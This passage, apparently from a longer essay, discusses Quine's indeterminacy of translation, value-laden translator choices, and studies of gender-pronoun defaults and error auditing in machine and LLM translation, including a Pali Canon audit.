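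The word *gavagai* is harder to translate than the sentence it appears in. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and an instance of rabbithood. The villagers might use *gavagai* as a term for any of these and still say yes on exactly the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a further test, in which the linguist points at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes doesn't prove that the word refers to whole rabbits, because the local expression that the linguist has translated as "is the same as" might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as". In that case, someone talking about rabbit parts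 would also say yes.

To translate the rest of the language, the linguist cuts utterances into recurring pieces and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they form a manual that translates every sentence the villagers could produce into English, including those that nobody can check by observation. Quine concluded that two linguists could write manuals that both fit everything the villagers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences. A manual gains no support from never failing on the uncheckable sentences, because with them "mishap is impossible".

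Quine had no real example of two rival translation manuals. To produce one, someone would have to translate an entire language from scratch twice, but known languages already have established equivalents.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

The Chinese sentence about the old man also has two translations, but there the translator only lacks information that a telephone call could supply. Quine's linguist could know how the villagers would answer every possible question, and "rabbit" and "rabbit parts" would both still fit. *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (Quine, 1987) argues that nothing remains hidden at that point, because the villagers themselves learned the language from public behaviour. Quine concludes that there is "no fact of the matter" when two translators disagree and no behaviour could bear on their disagreement.

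Quine did not think this of physics, although more than one theory may also fit physicists' observations, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. He thought nature is one way or the other, even if no observation could reveal which. He also drew the contrast without appealing to hidden facts. If we choose one of the complete theories of nature that fit every possible observation and treat it as true, we settle every question about particles and planets, but both translation manuals still fit.

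The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that translation is merely underdetermined, as any theory is. Any set of data about tables and trees fits many theories, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had "missed" the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy, rather than dismissed it.

That retort succeeds only if all facts about meaning are facts about behaviour. If something in speakers' minds or brains also fixes what they mean, a complete theory of nature would include it and might well rule out one of the manuals. Quine excluded this because, he argued, everyone learns language by watching and being corrected, so "in linguistics one has no choice" but to be a behaviourist. But how someone acquires a skill does not establish what the skill consists of. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, adds that speakers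 know their own meanings from the inside. He points out that no experiment rules out that space changes its structure whenever nobody is testing it, and we don't call space indeterminate for that reason. Montminy, in *Analyticity and Translation*, argues that Quine's own positive account of meaning makes the indeterminacy thesis false. Dolan (1967) had reached a similar verdict in *Mechanical Translation*, a journal for people trying to build translation programs.

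### Davidson's principle of charity

Quine's student Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter must work out both what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes. Knowing either would reveal the other, but the interpreter starts with neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as rational and most of the speaker's beliefs as true. If it is raining and a speaker says "Es regnet", the interpreter assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain, and infers that the sentence is about rain. The interpreter may still attribute a false belief when that makes better sense of what the speaker does.

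Charity still leaves the interpreter with choices. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can decide that this person uses "blue" to mean green and is right, or that the person means blue and is mistaken about emeralds. Davidson thought that nothing in the world makes one interpretation correct and the other wrong, and that either will do if the interpreter sticks to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered this indeterminacy harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Thermometers can show different numbers for the same temperature, but the temperature is still real. He concluded, against Quine, that there are likewise facts about meaning.

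Quine also used a form of charity. He wrote that we should be more suspicious of a translation the more absurd the beliefs it attributes to a people. Some anthropologists had described "prelogical" peoples who accepted outright contradictions. Quine thought it much more likely that the translator had misunderstood the word for *not*.

### A proof and a conjecture

Quine's thesis combines two claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that he came to treat them very differently. The claim about individual terms, such as *gavagai*, has what he called a "trivial proof". Choose any rule *f* that pairs each object with a different object, never using the same one twice. Reinterpret each name *a* so that it refers to *f*(*a*), and reinterpret each predicate *P* as *P*\*, which is true of *f*(*x*) exactly when *P* is true of *x*. Then for every name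 and predicate:

*P*\*(*f*(*a*)) is true if and only if *P*(*a*) is true

In Davidson's example, every reference shifts 100 miles south. "Rome" now refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The two changes cancel out, so "Rome is a city in Italy" remains true, as does every other true sentence. The shift therefore makes no difference to anybody who relies on the sentence as a whole.

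The claim about whole sentences would matter more, because the rival translations would differ in what they told the reader. Quine argued for it by imagining two translators who accept the same scientific theory. One attributes that theory to the villagers, while the other attributes a strange alternative that fits the same observations, and no observation shows who is right. Robert Kirk, a British philosopher, objected that the argument works only if a correct translation need only match the observations, and that anyone who grants this has already granted the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a translation should also preserve the links between sentences, so that someone who accepts one of them is about as likely to accept another, and nobody knows whether two rival manuals could both do that. Quine himself eventually called this half of the thesis a "conjecture",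 although he had a proof of the other half, which concerns choices that make no practical difference.

### From choice to value-laden choice

Even if the conjecture is true, it shows only that translators make choices, not that those choices involve values. A linguist who buys a gavagai at the village market will come home with the same animal, at the same price, whichever translation manual they use. Quine made this point himself, writing that what never surfaces in anyone's behaviour "can do no harm". He did describe translators as weighing "incommensurable values", but his example was how many odd beliefs to attribute to the speakers to keep their grammar simple. Scientists make similar trade-offs when they choose between theories, usually without favouring anyone. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan criticises writers who moved too quickly from the idea that evidence leaves room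 for choice to sweeping conclusions, including that texts have no determinate meaning.

The argument needs a further premise, that readers act differently depending on which translation they get and that the difference favours one person, interest or moral view over another. Choosing "begin" or "start" does not change what readers do. When a French recipe asks for *une noix de beurre*, literally a walnut of butter, the translator may write "a teaspoon" or "a tablespoon". Readers will make different sauces, but no one has a stake in the outcome. The sentence about the old man meets both conditions.

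That sentence is not an example of Quine's indeterminacy, because there was a fact about who helped whom. Ordinary ambiguity can also lead to a value-laden choice when the translator cannot ask what was meant. Quine's kind of indeterminacy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a choice to be value-laden.

Davidson's emerald example is closer to a case where the translator's choice has consequences. The Vietnamese word *xanh* covers both blue and green, although speakers can add a word to specify which. Suppose a witness says that a car was *xanh*, and the translator writes "blue". If the police later find a green car, the witness looks unreliable. Davidson could treat such choices as harmless because his interpreter knows which scheme is in use and adjusts everything else to match, as we do when we read a thermometer in Fahrenheit. A court that reads only the English cannot make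 that adjustment.

### What the target language demands

The linguist Roman Jakobson identified a common source of such choices in his 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*. He argued that languages differ mainly in what they *must* convey, not in what they can. Any language can express a missing distinction by adding words, but its grammar may also require information that the original never gave, which forces the translator to choose.

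Jakobson's example was the English sentence "I hired a worker". A Russian translator has to choose between *nanyal*, which presents the hiring as completed, and *nanimal*, which does not. Russian also requires a noun for either a male or a female worker, a problem similar to that of gendered pronouns. A translator going from Russian to English has to decide between "a worker" and "the worker", because Russian has no articles.

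The context usually shows which verb to use, but when it doesn't, the choice may matter a lot. In a dispute over unpaid wages, *nanyal* suggests that the hiring went through, while *nanimal* leaves that open, which helps the employer. Unlike Quine's linguist, this translator has two options that any Russian reader can tell apart.

### What the translation is for

Grammar explains only some of a translator's decisions. In the late 1970s the German scholar Hans Vermeer proposed that the right translation depends on its purpose, which he called the *skopos*, from the Greek for "aim". In the theory he developed with Katharina Reiss, a translation should first serve its purpose and then make sense to its readers. Fidelity to the original matters too, but the purpose determines what kind is needed. The same text may therefore have several correct translations.

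Take a sentence from a German landlord's letter: *Wir bitten Sie, die Wohnung bis zum 31. März zu räumen.* If a friend is translating for a tenant who needs to know what is going on, a good version is:

"Your landlord wants you out of the flat by 31 March."

The German verb *bitten* means "to ask", but businesses routinely use it for things they expect people to do. A tenant who read only "we ask" might think it safe to ignore the letter. If the translation is for a court that must decide whether the letter was a valid notice to leave, a better version is:

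"We ask you to vacate the apartment by 31 March."

The tenant's lawyer may want to argue that this was only a request, and the version written for the tenant would have hidden that argument from the judge. Each translation is accurate enough for its own purpose but would serve the tenant badly if used for the other. A system given the German sentence with no stated purpose will apply some default.

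Vermeer's theory gives considerable power to the person who commissions the work. If the landlord were paying, the translator might make the letter sound more like an order. Christiane Nord, another German translation scholar, responded to this concern by adding a duty of loyalty to the original author and the readers as well as the client. Carpuat and colleagues describe three accounts of a translator's duties that differ more sharply. One requires the translator to preserve the precise meaning and form of the original, whatever the consequences. Another lets the translator change the text if the client asks. The third is concerned with social justice, and under it the ethical course may be to refuse the job.

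Their example of strict fidelity is the British scholar Peter Newmark, who nevertheless thought that translators needed two methods. Semantic translation keeps as close to the author's exact meaning as the grammar of the new language allows. Communicative translation aims to have the same effect on its readers as the original had on its own. The French sign *Chien méchant* becomes "savage dog" in a semantic translation and "Beware of the dog" in a communicative one. Newmark recommended the communicative method for public notices and most informative writing, and the semantic method for texts where the author's wording matters, such as literature or an important political statement.

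An institution could narrow the options by insisting on literal translation, but somebody would still have chosen literalness as the aim. Quine noticed that linguists prefer translations whose parts line up with the parts of the original, then begin to treat this alignment as a goal, even though it depends on how they first divided up the sentences.

### Fluency and the invisible translator

In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), the American translator and scholar Lawrence Venuti objected that publishers and reviewers praise a translation when it reads as though the author had written it in English. Most English readers would not think of this preference as a choice. Venuti called this way of translating domestication, because it fits a foreign text to the values and expectations of its new readers. The alternative, foreignization, preserves some of the original's strangeness. Both have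 drawbacks. A foreignizing translation, for example, can be hard to read and may make its author sound odd.

One of his examples is the poet Robert Graves's 1957 translation of the Roman historian Suetonius. In the Latin, Julius Caesar's reputation for *pudicitia*, or sexual modesty, suffered from his *contubernium* (sharing a tent or living in close company) with King Nicomedes. Graves translated this as a charge of "unnatural practices". Venuti objected that the Latin is fairly noncommittal, while the English condemns sex between men in the language of 1950s Britain. Graves's choice of words favours a moral view, and a reader without Latin would probably attribute it to Suetonius.

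The passage reads smoothly, which makes the choice harder to notice, since there is no clumsy phrase that might send a reader back to the original. Research on machine translation suggests that this is a general problem. Carpuat and colleagues report that awkward wording tends to reduce readers' trust more than errors of meaning do, even though errors of meaning can mislead them more seriously. Readers may therefore trust a fluent system more than its accuracy justifies.

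### Settled equivalents and professional rules

Much of translators' work involves few decisions of this kind. For example, EU law assigns the code H225 to the chemical label warning "Highly flammable liquid and vapour" and gives the official wording in each EU language. The French is *Liquide et vapeurs très inflammables*. A translator working on a solvent label should copy that phrase, even if they can think of a more elegant one. The task is fully mechanical because officials have already chosen the wording and the translator only has to look it up.

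Technical language was one of the hardest cases for Quine. He doubted that anyone could put "Neutrinos lack mass" into his imagined language without inventing words or changing how existing ones are used. Between English and French, such sentences are often among the easiest to translate, because physicists in both countries read the same papers and have agreed on the terms. Quine acknowledged that translation between English and Hungarian benefits from "traditional equations" that grew up within a shared culture. He thought these equations create an illusion of a common meaning behind the words, but the translation can still serve a customer who needs a pump manual in Hungarian. The practical question is how much of a text the settled equivalents cover. They cover nearly all of a hazard label and much of a pump manual, but much less of a neighbour's letter.

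Professional rules also limit what a translator may decide. The code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators forbids members to add, omit or alter content, and the US federal courts impose a similar duty on their interpreters. These rules exclude much that skopos theory might permit. They would make the version of the landlord's letter written for the tenant unacceptable in court, and would stop a translator from toning down an insult to please a client.

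But a translator cannot strictly follow a ban on additions when the target language requires one. Any Russian verb they choose for "I hired a worker" will add something about the hiring. The rule also leaves open how much to help a writer who expresses themselves badly. Carpuat and colleagues note that professionals routinely clarify the intended meaning of a sentence with poor punctuation. In a letter of complaint, this is charity in Davidson's sense, and it makes the complainant sound more credible than a translation that kept the confusion would.

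Under the Australian code, a translator who finds something unclear should ask, which is a sensible approach in many of these cases. If there is nobody to ask, a human translator can add a note. A program that returns only a finished translation does neither.

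## Pronouns that force a machine translator to choose

Persian uses one pronoun, *u*, for both "he" and "she", and Turkish uses *o*. English usually requires a translator to choose, so these pronouns clearly illustrate Jakobson's point about what a language must convey. They are also easy to study, because researchers can run thousands of sentences containing them through a translation program and count the English pronouns in the output.

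### One sentence in Persian

Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested translation systems on sentences like this one:

*Barādar va khāhar dar yek edāre kār mikonand va u tarfi' gereft.*

Word for word, it reads "brother and sister in one office work and he/she promotion got". A Persian speaker could use this sentence whether the brother or the sister got the promotion. A translator who has only the sentence can't tell which happened, so either pronoun will be wrong in one of the two cases.

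Knowledge of the world helps only with the odds. If the brother gets the promotion in a share *p* of such cases, no translator who has to name one sibling can have an error rate lower than:

min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.6, even a model that estimates *p* perfectly will be wrong about at least 40% of the siblings. Skill matters when the sentence contains a clue. In another test sentence, Mr. Adams is a mechanic, Miss Thompson is a lawyer, and *u* works with cars, so a good translator writes "he".

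The translator of the promotion sentence has several options. "He got a promotion" and "she got a promotion" are both fluent, but both add information that isn't in the Persian. "They got a promotion" avoids gender, but many readers will think that both siblings were promoted. Singular "they" works better when the sentence mentions only one person. "One of them got a promotion" doesn't specify which sibling, but it makes the speaker sound vague about a person they probably had in mind.

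The translator could also supply both versions. The reader then knows that information is missing, but a clerk who has to enter one name on a form still has to pick. Asking the user takes time, and although it works when users are translating their own sentences, someone reading a stranger's letter usually doesn't know the answer.

The choice of pronoun becomes value-laden when something depends on who was promoted. If the sister is suing the employer for passing her over, translating the sentence as "she got a promotion" could ruin her case.

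### The early experiments

In April 2018, for *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put each of 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into a sentence meaning "he/she is a ___" in 12 languages that leave the gender open, then ran the sentences through Google Translate. The English had a male pronoun in 58.9% of cases, a female one in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%. They could not extract a pronoun from the rest. Women's average share of these occupations was 35.9%, about three times the share of translations with a female pronoun.

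The translator used female pronouns for 34.3% of Hungarian sentences, 2.7% of Turkish ones and none of the Japanese ones. For science and engineering jobs, 71.6% of translations used male pronouns and 4.2% used female ones. In a smaller test with 21 adjectives, the translator used female pronouns more often than male ones for "shy" and never used female pronouns for "guilty".

Prates and colleagues assumed that a translation program may reflect the inequality in society but shouldn't exceed it. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, compared Google's translations of Hungarian job sentences with employment figures and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as masculine or feminine. The translations were closer to the survey. They found bias against both sexes, though much more often against women. Other possible standards are an even split between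 men and women, or no gendered pronouns at all. The Hungarian sentence can't show which standard is right, and a program whose totals matched the employment figures would still be guessing each engineer's gender.

The WinoMT test measures whether a system translates a person's gender correctly when the English sentence makes it clear. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, gave six systems 3,888 English sentences to translate into languages with gendered nouns, eight in all. One was "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". *Her* shows that the doctor is a woman, so the Spanish should be *la doctora*. Google Translate got the gender right in 63.6% of the French translations and 37.7% of the Russian ones. The best result was Microsoft's 74.1% in German. The systems did better when the person's gender fitted the stereotype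 of the job. Adding stereotypical adjectives to the English, "pretty" for women and "handsome" for men, raised Google's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 63.5%.

All but 240 of the WinoMT sentences state the gender, so most of these failures are errors. The occupation sentences are much better evidence that translation requires judgment, because they had no correct gender for Google Translate to choose.

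### How a preference becomes a rule

Suppose 1,000 sentences leave the gender open and a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 in each. Translators who choose independently at that rate will write "he" about 600 times, and rarely fewer than 570 or more than 630. A system that always picks the model's most likely word will write "he" all 1,000 times, even though the estimated probability is still 0.6 in each sentence.

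Many systems fall somewhere in between, depending on a setting called temperature, *T*, which controls how strongly the selection favours likely words. With two options, the chance of "he" is:

0.6^(1/*T*) / (0.6^(1/*T*) + 0.4^(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 1, the system writes "he" about 600 times, compared with about 692 times at 0.5 and about 983 times at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, the count approaches 1,000.

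Engineers have a good reason to prefer the most likely word, which is that it produces fewer mistakes. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people really are men. The system that always writes "he" gets 400 people wrong. The translators who follow the frequency get 480 wrong on average, because they call 240 of the men "she" and 240 of the women "he". But all of the system's mistakes are about women. An engineer who sets the temperature is therefore deciding a question of fairness, whether to make fewer mistakes or to spread them more evenly, though probably while thinking about fluency.

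Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured the effect in German-to-English translation. They compared random sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable translation as a whole. Sampling produced "she" in 35% of the cases where the human translation had it, and beam search did so in 4%. The comparison is imperfect because they trained the beam-search model far less, to match the two systems' overall quality scores. German also usually shows who is male or female, so many of the failures were errors.

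*First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) describes a way to reduce the problem without retraining the model. The method makes the search keep candidate translations with different genders, then ranks them using clues in the original. This helps with the doctor in WinoMT, but the promotion sentence contains no such clue.

Human translators don't choose pronouns at random either, and any one of them may write "he" out of habit. But habits vary from translator to translator, while a single program applies the same default for all its users. Carpuat and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that more than a billion people use machine translation, and that 99.97% of them are not professional translators.

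### Translate With Care

Zahraei and Emami's test set has 3,950 items in Persian, Turkish, Indonesian, Finnish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. GPT-4 drafted most of the English sentences, and people wrote 514. Google Translate then translated them into the six languages, and native speakers corrected the results. A typical item mentions a man and a woman and then uses a genderless pronoun for one of them. In 1,567 items, a clue shows which person the pronoun refers to. Another 1,593 have no clue but invite a stereotype, for example by saying that one of two colleagues won the Nobel prize. The remaining 790 have no clue and don't invite a stereotype.

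GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89% of the items with a clue, compared with 55% for Google Translate. The table shows what each of the six systems wrote when there was no clue and a stereotype might influence the choice. It leaves out other wordings and incomplete translations.

| System | "he" | "she" | "they" | "one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 75% | 19% | 1% | under 1% |
| NLLB-200 (1.3B) | 68% | 27% | 1% | under 1% |
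| GPT-4 | 60% | 22% | 13% | 2% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 57% | 27% | 6% | under 1% |
| mBART-50 | 51% | 39% | 3% | under 1% |
| NLLB-200 (600M) | 47% | 46% | 1% | under 1% |

The preference for "he" depended on the sentence's topic. In sentences about leadership, Google Translate wrote "he" 5.9 times as often as "she", and GPT-4 wrote it 4.3 times as often. In sentences about traits that people associate with women, such as kindness, the ratio was 2.8 for Google Translate and 1.5 for GPT-4.

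The choice of pronoun can also change who a sentence is about. In one Turkish item, the first sentence means "Sally and Adam are rivals" and the second means that *o* runs faster. GPT-4, Google Translate and two other systems translated the second as "He runs faster", which makes Adam the faster runner.

Zahraei and Emami accepted only "one" as correct here, as in "One runs faster". By that standard, GPT-4 failed nearly all the open items, including those where it wrote "they". The standard is reasonable for a sentence about two people, where "they" could mean both, but would be too harsh for a sentence about a single doctor.

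They then trained mBART-50, an older open model, on examples from the set. On the test items that invite a stereotype, its share of neutral pronouns rose from under 1% to 93%. Some of that improvement came from learning the one word that the test rewards, and the model became slightly worse at general translation. Still, the result shows that developers can easily change a default.

### Results from 2026

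Newer systems still default strongly to the masculine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, on translating 1,827 sentences into Spanish and French from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. All 15 favoured masculine job titles. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, yet the systems used the masculine in Spanish about 24 times as often as that figure would predict. GPT-5 followed the employment figures most closely, with a correlation of 0.49 in Spanish, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.19.

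These numbers probably overstate the problem for an ordinary user. Spanish and French speakers also use the masculine when they don't know someone's gender, so a masculine job title is weaker evidence of the person's gender than "he" is in English. Murillo and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 for several models to make the experiment repeatable, and they acknowledge that people normally use higher settings.

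Training can make a machine translator better at following pronouns while either strengthening or weakening its tendency to use the masculine when the English gives no gender. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,582 pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in using "he" or "she", plus versions with "they". TowerPlus, a model tuned for translation, followed the pronouns best, getting both sentences of a pair right in 64% to 87% of cases, depending on the target language. The model it was built from managed 10% to 24%. But when the English gave no gender, TowerPlus used the masculine 89% to 93% of the time, more than any other model in the study. A second model built from the same base also became better at following pronouns, but its masculine default weakened.

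Manna and colleagues also looked for the components of the models that respond to "he" and "she". In one model translating into Italian, they switched off four of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. In 74% of the cases where the model had correctly preferred a feminine article, it now preferred the masculine. The opposite change happened in only 10% of cases. This suggests that the model writes the masculine unless something in the sentence leads it to write the feminine, although the masculine signal may pass through parts of the model that the experiment didn't change. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may have different defaults. They will still need a default, because the Persian sentence gives them no additional information.

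### Giving the choice back to the user

Three months after Prates and colleagues released their paper, Google Translate began giving both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the Turkish *o bir doktor*. Kuczmarski (2018) announced the change in December 2018 in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*.

Sentences that left gender open were hard to detect. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous, but the program couldn't find them all by looking for the pronoun *o*. The question *Biliyor mu?* can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" and contains no pronoun. Google therefore trained a classifier on thousands of human-labelled examples. When the classifier flagged a sentence, the system produced masculine and feminine translations separately and showed both only if they differed in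 gender alone. Otherwise, the user saw a single default translation.

That final check rejected too many translations. In *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, Johnson (2020) reported that the method failed to show both forms for up to 40% of eligible queries. The replacement translated the sentence once and then rewrote the result with the other gender. Google counted a translation as biased if it chose a gender that the original left unspecified. By this measure, the new method removed 95% of the bias in Turkish, up from 60%. When the system offered two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Google also added Persian, Finnish and Hungarian.

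Practical separation works well here for short sentences. The program can detect when the source leaves gender unspecified, and it shows the user both main options, though the first version offered nothing for non-binary people. The definition of bias is also right, because it counts choosing a gender as a problem even when "he" happens to be correct.

The weakness is that a missed gap looks the same to the user as no gap. Suppose 10 of every 100 queries leave the pronoun open and the program misses four of them. The user sees 94 single translations and can't tell which four depend on a choice the program made.

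Translating the English back into Persian won't reveal that the program chose the pronoun's gender. "He got a promotion" becomes *u tarfi' gereft*, exactly what the original said, so the check appears to confirm the translation. Carpuat and colleagues describe an experiment in which back-translation made people more confident in a text they were about to send but did not improve the text. They also report that comparing several programs can help readers understand a text. That would help here only if the programs had different defaults, and most default to "he".

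### Long texts and levels of politeness

According to MultiLingual's *Addressing the Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Google's paired translations disappeared when the user entered more than one sentence. Part of the difficulty is that a text that mentions *n* people of unknown gender has 2ⁿ possible versions, so a text that mentions ten has 1,024.

Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, found a way round this. Their example is "The secretary was angry with the boss", which has four Spanish versions, although earlier tools offered only an all-masculine and an all-feminine one. Their system writes a single text with slots:

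(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa).

It also links each slot to a person, so choosing *la secretaria* changes the adjective to *enojada*. The user makes one choice per person instead of reading every combination.

Someone translating a long document may still face dozens of questions. Logovista customers rarely used such menus, which suggests that many people won't answer them. Small failures in detection also add up. If a program catches 95% of gaps and its misses are independent, it will catch all 20 gaps in a letter only 36% of the time. In Persian, it may also be unclear whether the *u* in one paragraph is the same person as the *u* in the next, in which case the program can't determine which slots to link.

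Politeness is harder still, and Zahraei and Emami list it among the problems they didn't test. To translate "Could you send me the file?" into German, a translator has to choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*. The right choice depends on the relationship between the two people, which can change, as when colleagues agree to switch to *du*. Using one form for the whole text also fails when a teacher says *du* to a pupil who answers with *Sie*.

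Korean and Japanese mark politeness in the verb endings of ordinary sentences, have more than two levels, and offer no neutral form comparable to "one of them". A program could settle many of the choices by asking at the start about the user's relationship to the recipient. But a tenant who speaks no Korean may know their landlord well and still not know how formal a complaint about the heating should be.

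## Separating error from interpretation in translated scripture and moral texts

An English translator has only a few options for a genderless pronoun, so researchers can count how often a system chooses each one. But a line of scripture may allow dozens of translations, and researchers have to identify which ones are wrong before they can count the choices. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) tried to identify such errors in language models' translations of the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism.

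### The Pali audit

Four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3) each translated 1,700 passages into English from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The models were given each passage without the surrounding text, and half the passages had 34 words or fewer.

The researchers compared the results with published translations by three Buddhist monks. Bhikkhu Sujato writes plain modern English, Thanissaro Bhikkhu writes for people who practise the teachings, and Bhikkhu Bodhi's editions are scholarly. Metzger and Phophichit (2026) had explained in *PaliBench* that one human translation is not enough, because a score based on it favours the scholarly tradition that produced it.

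Nobody could closely check all 6,800 machine translations, so the researchers first looked for unusual ones. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If *c* stands for the machine translation, *r*₁ to *r*₃ for the monks' versions and *m* for the average of those three, then:

drift = ‖*c* − *m*‖ / [(‖*r*₁ − *m*‖ + ‖*r*₂ − *m*‖ + ‖*r*₃ − *m*‖) / 3]

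A drift of 1 means that the machine translation is as far from the centre as the monks' versions are on average. Dividing by the monks' own spread lets a translation be farther from the centre, without a higher drift, in passages where the monks disagree more. The researchers sent all 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 to a panel of judges.

The judges were three other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Each received the Pali, the monks' versions and the machine translation, but was not told which model had written it. They also received the drift score, which measures how unusual the translation was, but were instructed not to treat unusualness as proof of error. Each judge chose one of five labels, and the majority choice normally became the final label.

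| Label | When to use it | Panel's total |
|---|---|---|
| Valid variation | The translation is defensible and differs mainly in style, terminology, syntax, length or interpretation | 865 |
| Minor error | A careful translator would correct it, but readers still get the main meaning | 169 |
| Major error | It would materially mislead someone who read only this version | 169 |
| Reference or alignment problem | The discrepancy comes from the monks' versions or from how the researchers matched them to the Pali | 0 |
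| Unsure, context needed | Nobody can judge it fairly without the surrounding text | 0 |

So 72% of the translations that looked least like the monks' were acceptable. Drift was still useful for finding major errors, which occurred in 8% of translations with a drift between 1.5 and 2 and 52% of those with a drift above 3.

The zero in the last row is surprising, since the monks had worked from whole texts and the models from fragments. That row's label was the audit's closest equivalent to a translator's request for more information, and the panel never agreed on it.

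### Two unusual translations

In one passage, the tempter Māra has failed to sway the Buddha, and his daughters ask which man he is grieving over. They promise to tie the man up with "the snare of lust" and bring him back. Their speech ends with *vasago te bhavissati*, which Sujato translates as "he'll fall under your sway". One model wrote "you will be under our control", which turns the promise into a threat to capture their own father.

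The Pali pronoun *taṃ*, which appears earlier in the verse, can mean either "him" or "you". Here it means "him", because *bhavissati* means "he will be" and the daughters have just asked about another man. Translating it as "you" is therefore an error, and all three judges called it major. Claude and Grok made this mistake, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrote "him".

In the other passage, a deity urges a monk called Samiddhi to enjoy sensual pleasures while he is young. Samiddhi replies that he doesn't know when his time will come, so *abhutvā bhikkhāmi*. The Pali verb can mean both "eat" and "enjoy". Sujato translates the phrase as "I seek alms before eating", but Bodhi has "without enjoying, I seek alms", and Thanissaro agrees with Bodhi. All three judges called the model's translation, "I beg without having enjoyed", valid, even though its drift was 4.67, compared with 2.48 for the mistake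 about Māra.

The judges were right, since two of the three monks read the line the same way. But the model still chose one reading, and someone who reads only its English translation won't learn that Samiddhi may be talking about a meal.

### How well the panel told them apart

To check the panel, one of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations from across the range of drift. The panel gave the same label to 240 of them (80%). This is only about four percentage points better than labelling every translation "valid", which would have matched the researcher on 227 of the 300 (76%).

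The panel did much better at separating major errors from valid variations, and never mistook one for the other. It labelled 10 of the researcher's 15 major errors as major and the other five as minor. However, it accepted 36 of the researcher's 58 minor errors as valid variations. Serious errors can therefore be told apart from interpretation, but small mistakes remain hard to distinguish from defensible choices.

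People also disagree about that line. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that human annotators marking errors in the same translations had agreement scores of 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher's labels are therefore an unreliable standard for minor errors, and Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent expert to check theirs.

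The audit also undercounts small mistakes because the panel saw only unusual translations. Of the 200 translations in the researcher's sample that fell below the drift threshold, 38 contained an error, but only three of these were major.

### What the "valid" label leaves open

The label "valid variation" covers changes in both style and doctrine. A follow-up study of 15,493 passages, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), lists *dukkha* among the terms whose translation affects how readers understand Buddhist teaching. Bodhi and Sujato usually translate it as "suffering", and Thanissaro as "stress". To many English readers, "stress" suggests a modern psychological complaint and "suffering" something graver. A model could always write "suffering" without making an error, but its readers would never see the alternative.

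The panel's totals would be the same whether the 865 valid translations were spread evenly across Buddhist schools of interpretation or all leaned towards one. A researcher could check this by recording whose reading each model's translation matches in passages where the monks disagree. Metzger and colleagues did not record this, and they state that their judges do not settle doctrine.

The judges may also have the same defaults as the translators. No judge came from a company whose model had done the translating, which removes the most obvious source of favouritism, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which model judges favoured models that behaved like themselves.

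Almaghout and colleagues found a clear case of a shared default. Translation systems were supposed to produce Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that dominates written text. Human annotators scored these translations zero, as instructed, but the model judges gave them high scores despite having the same instruction.

*Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) describes a Llama model that wrote "Jesus" instead of "Christ" when translating a Kazakh sentence. Human annotators flagged this as a shift from theological to more neutral language, but the model judge reported no bias. This is only one sentence, but an audit of translated scripture would need to catch changes like it.

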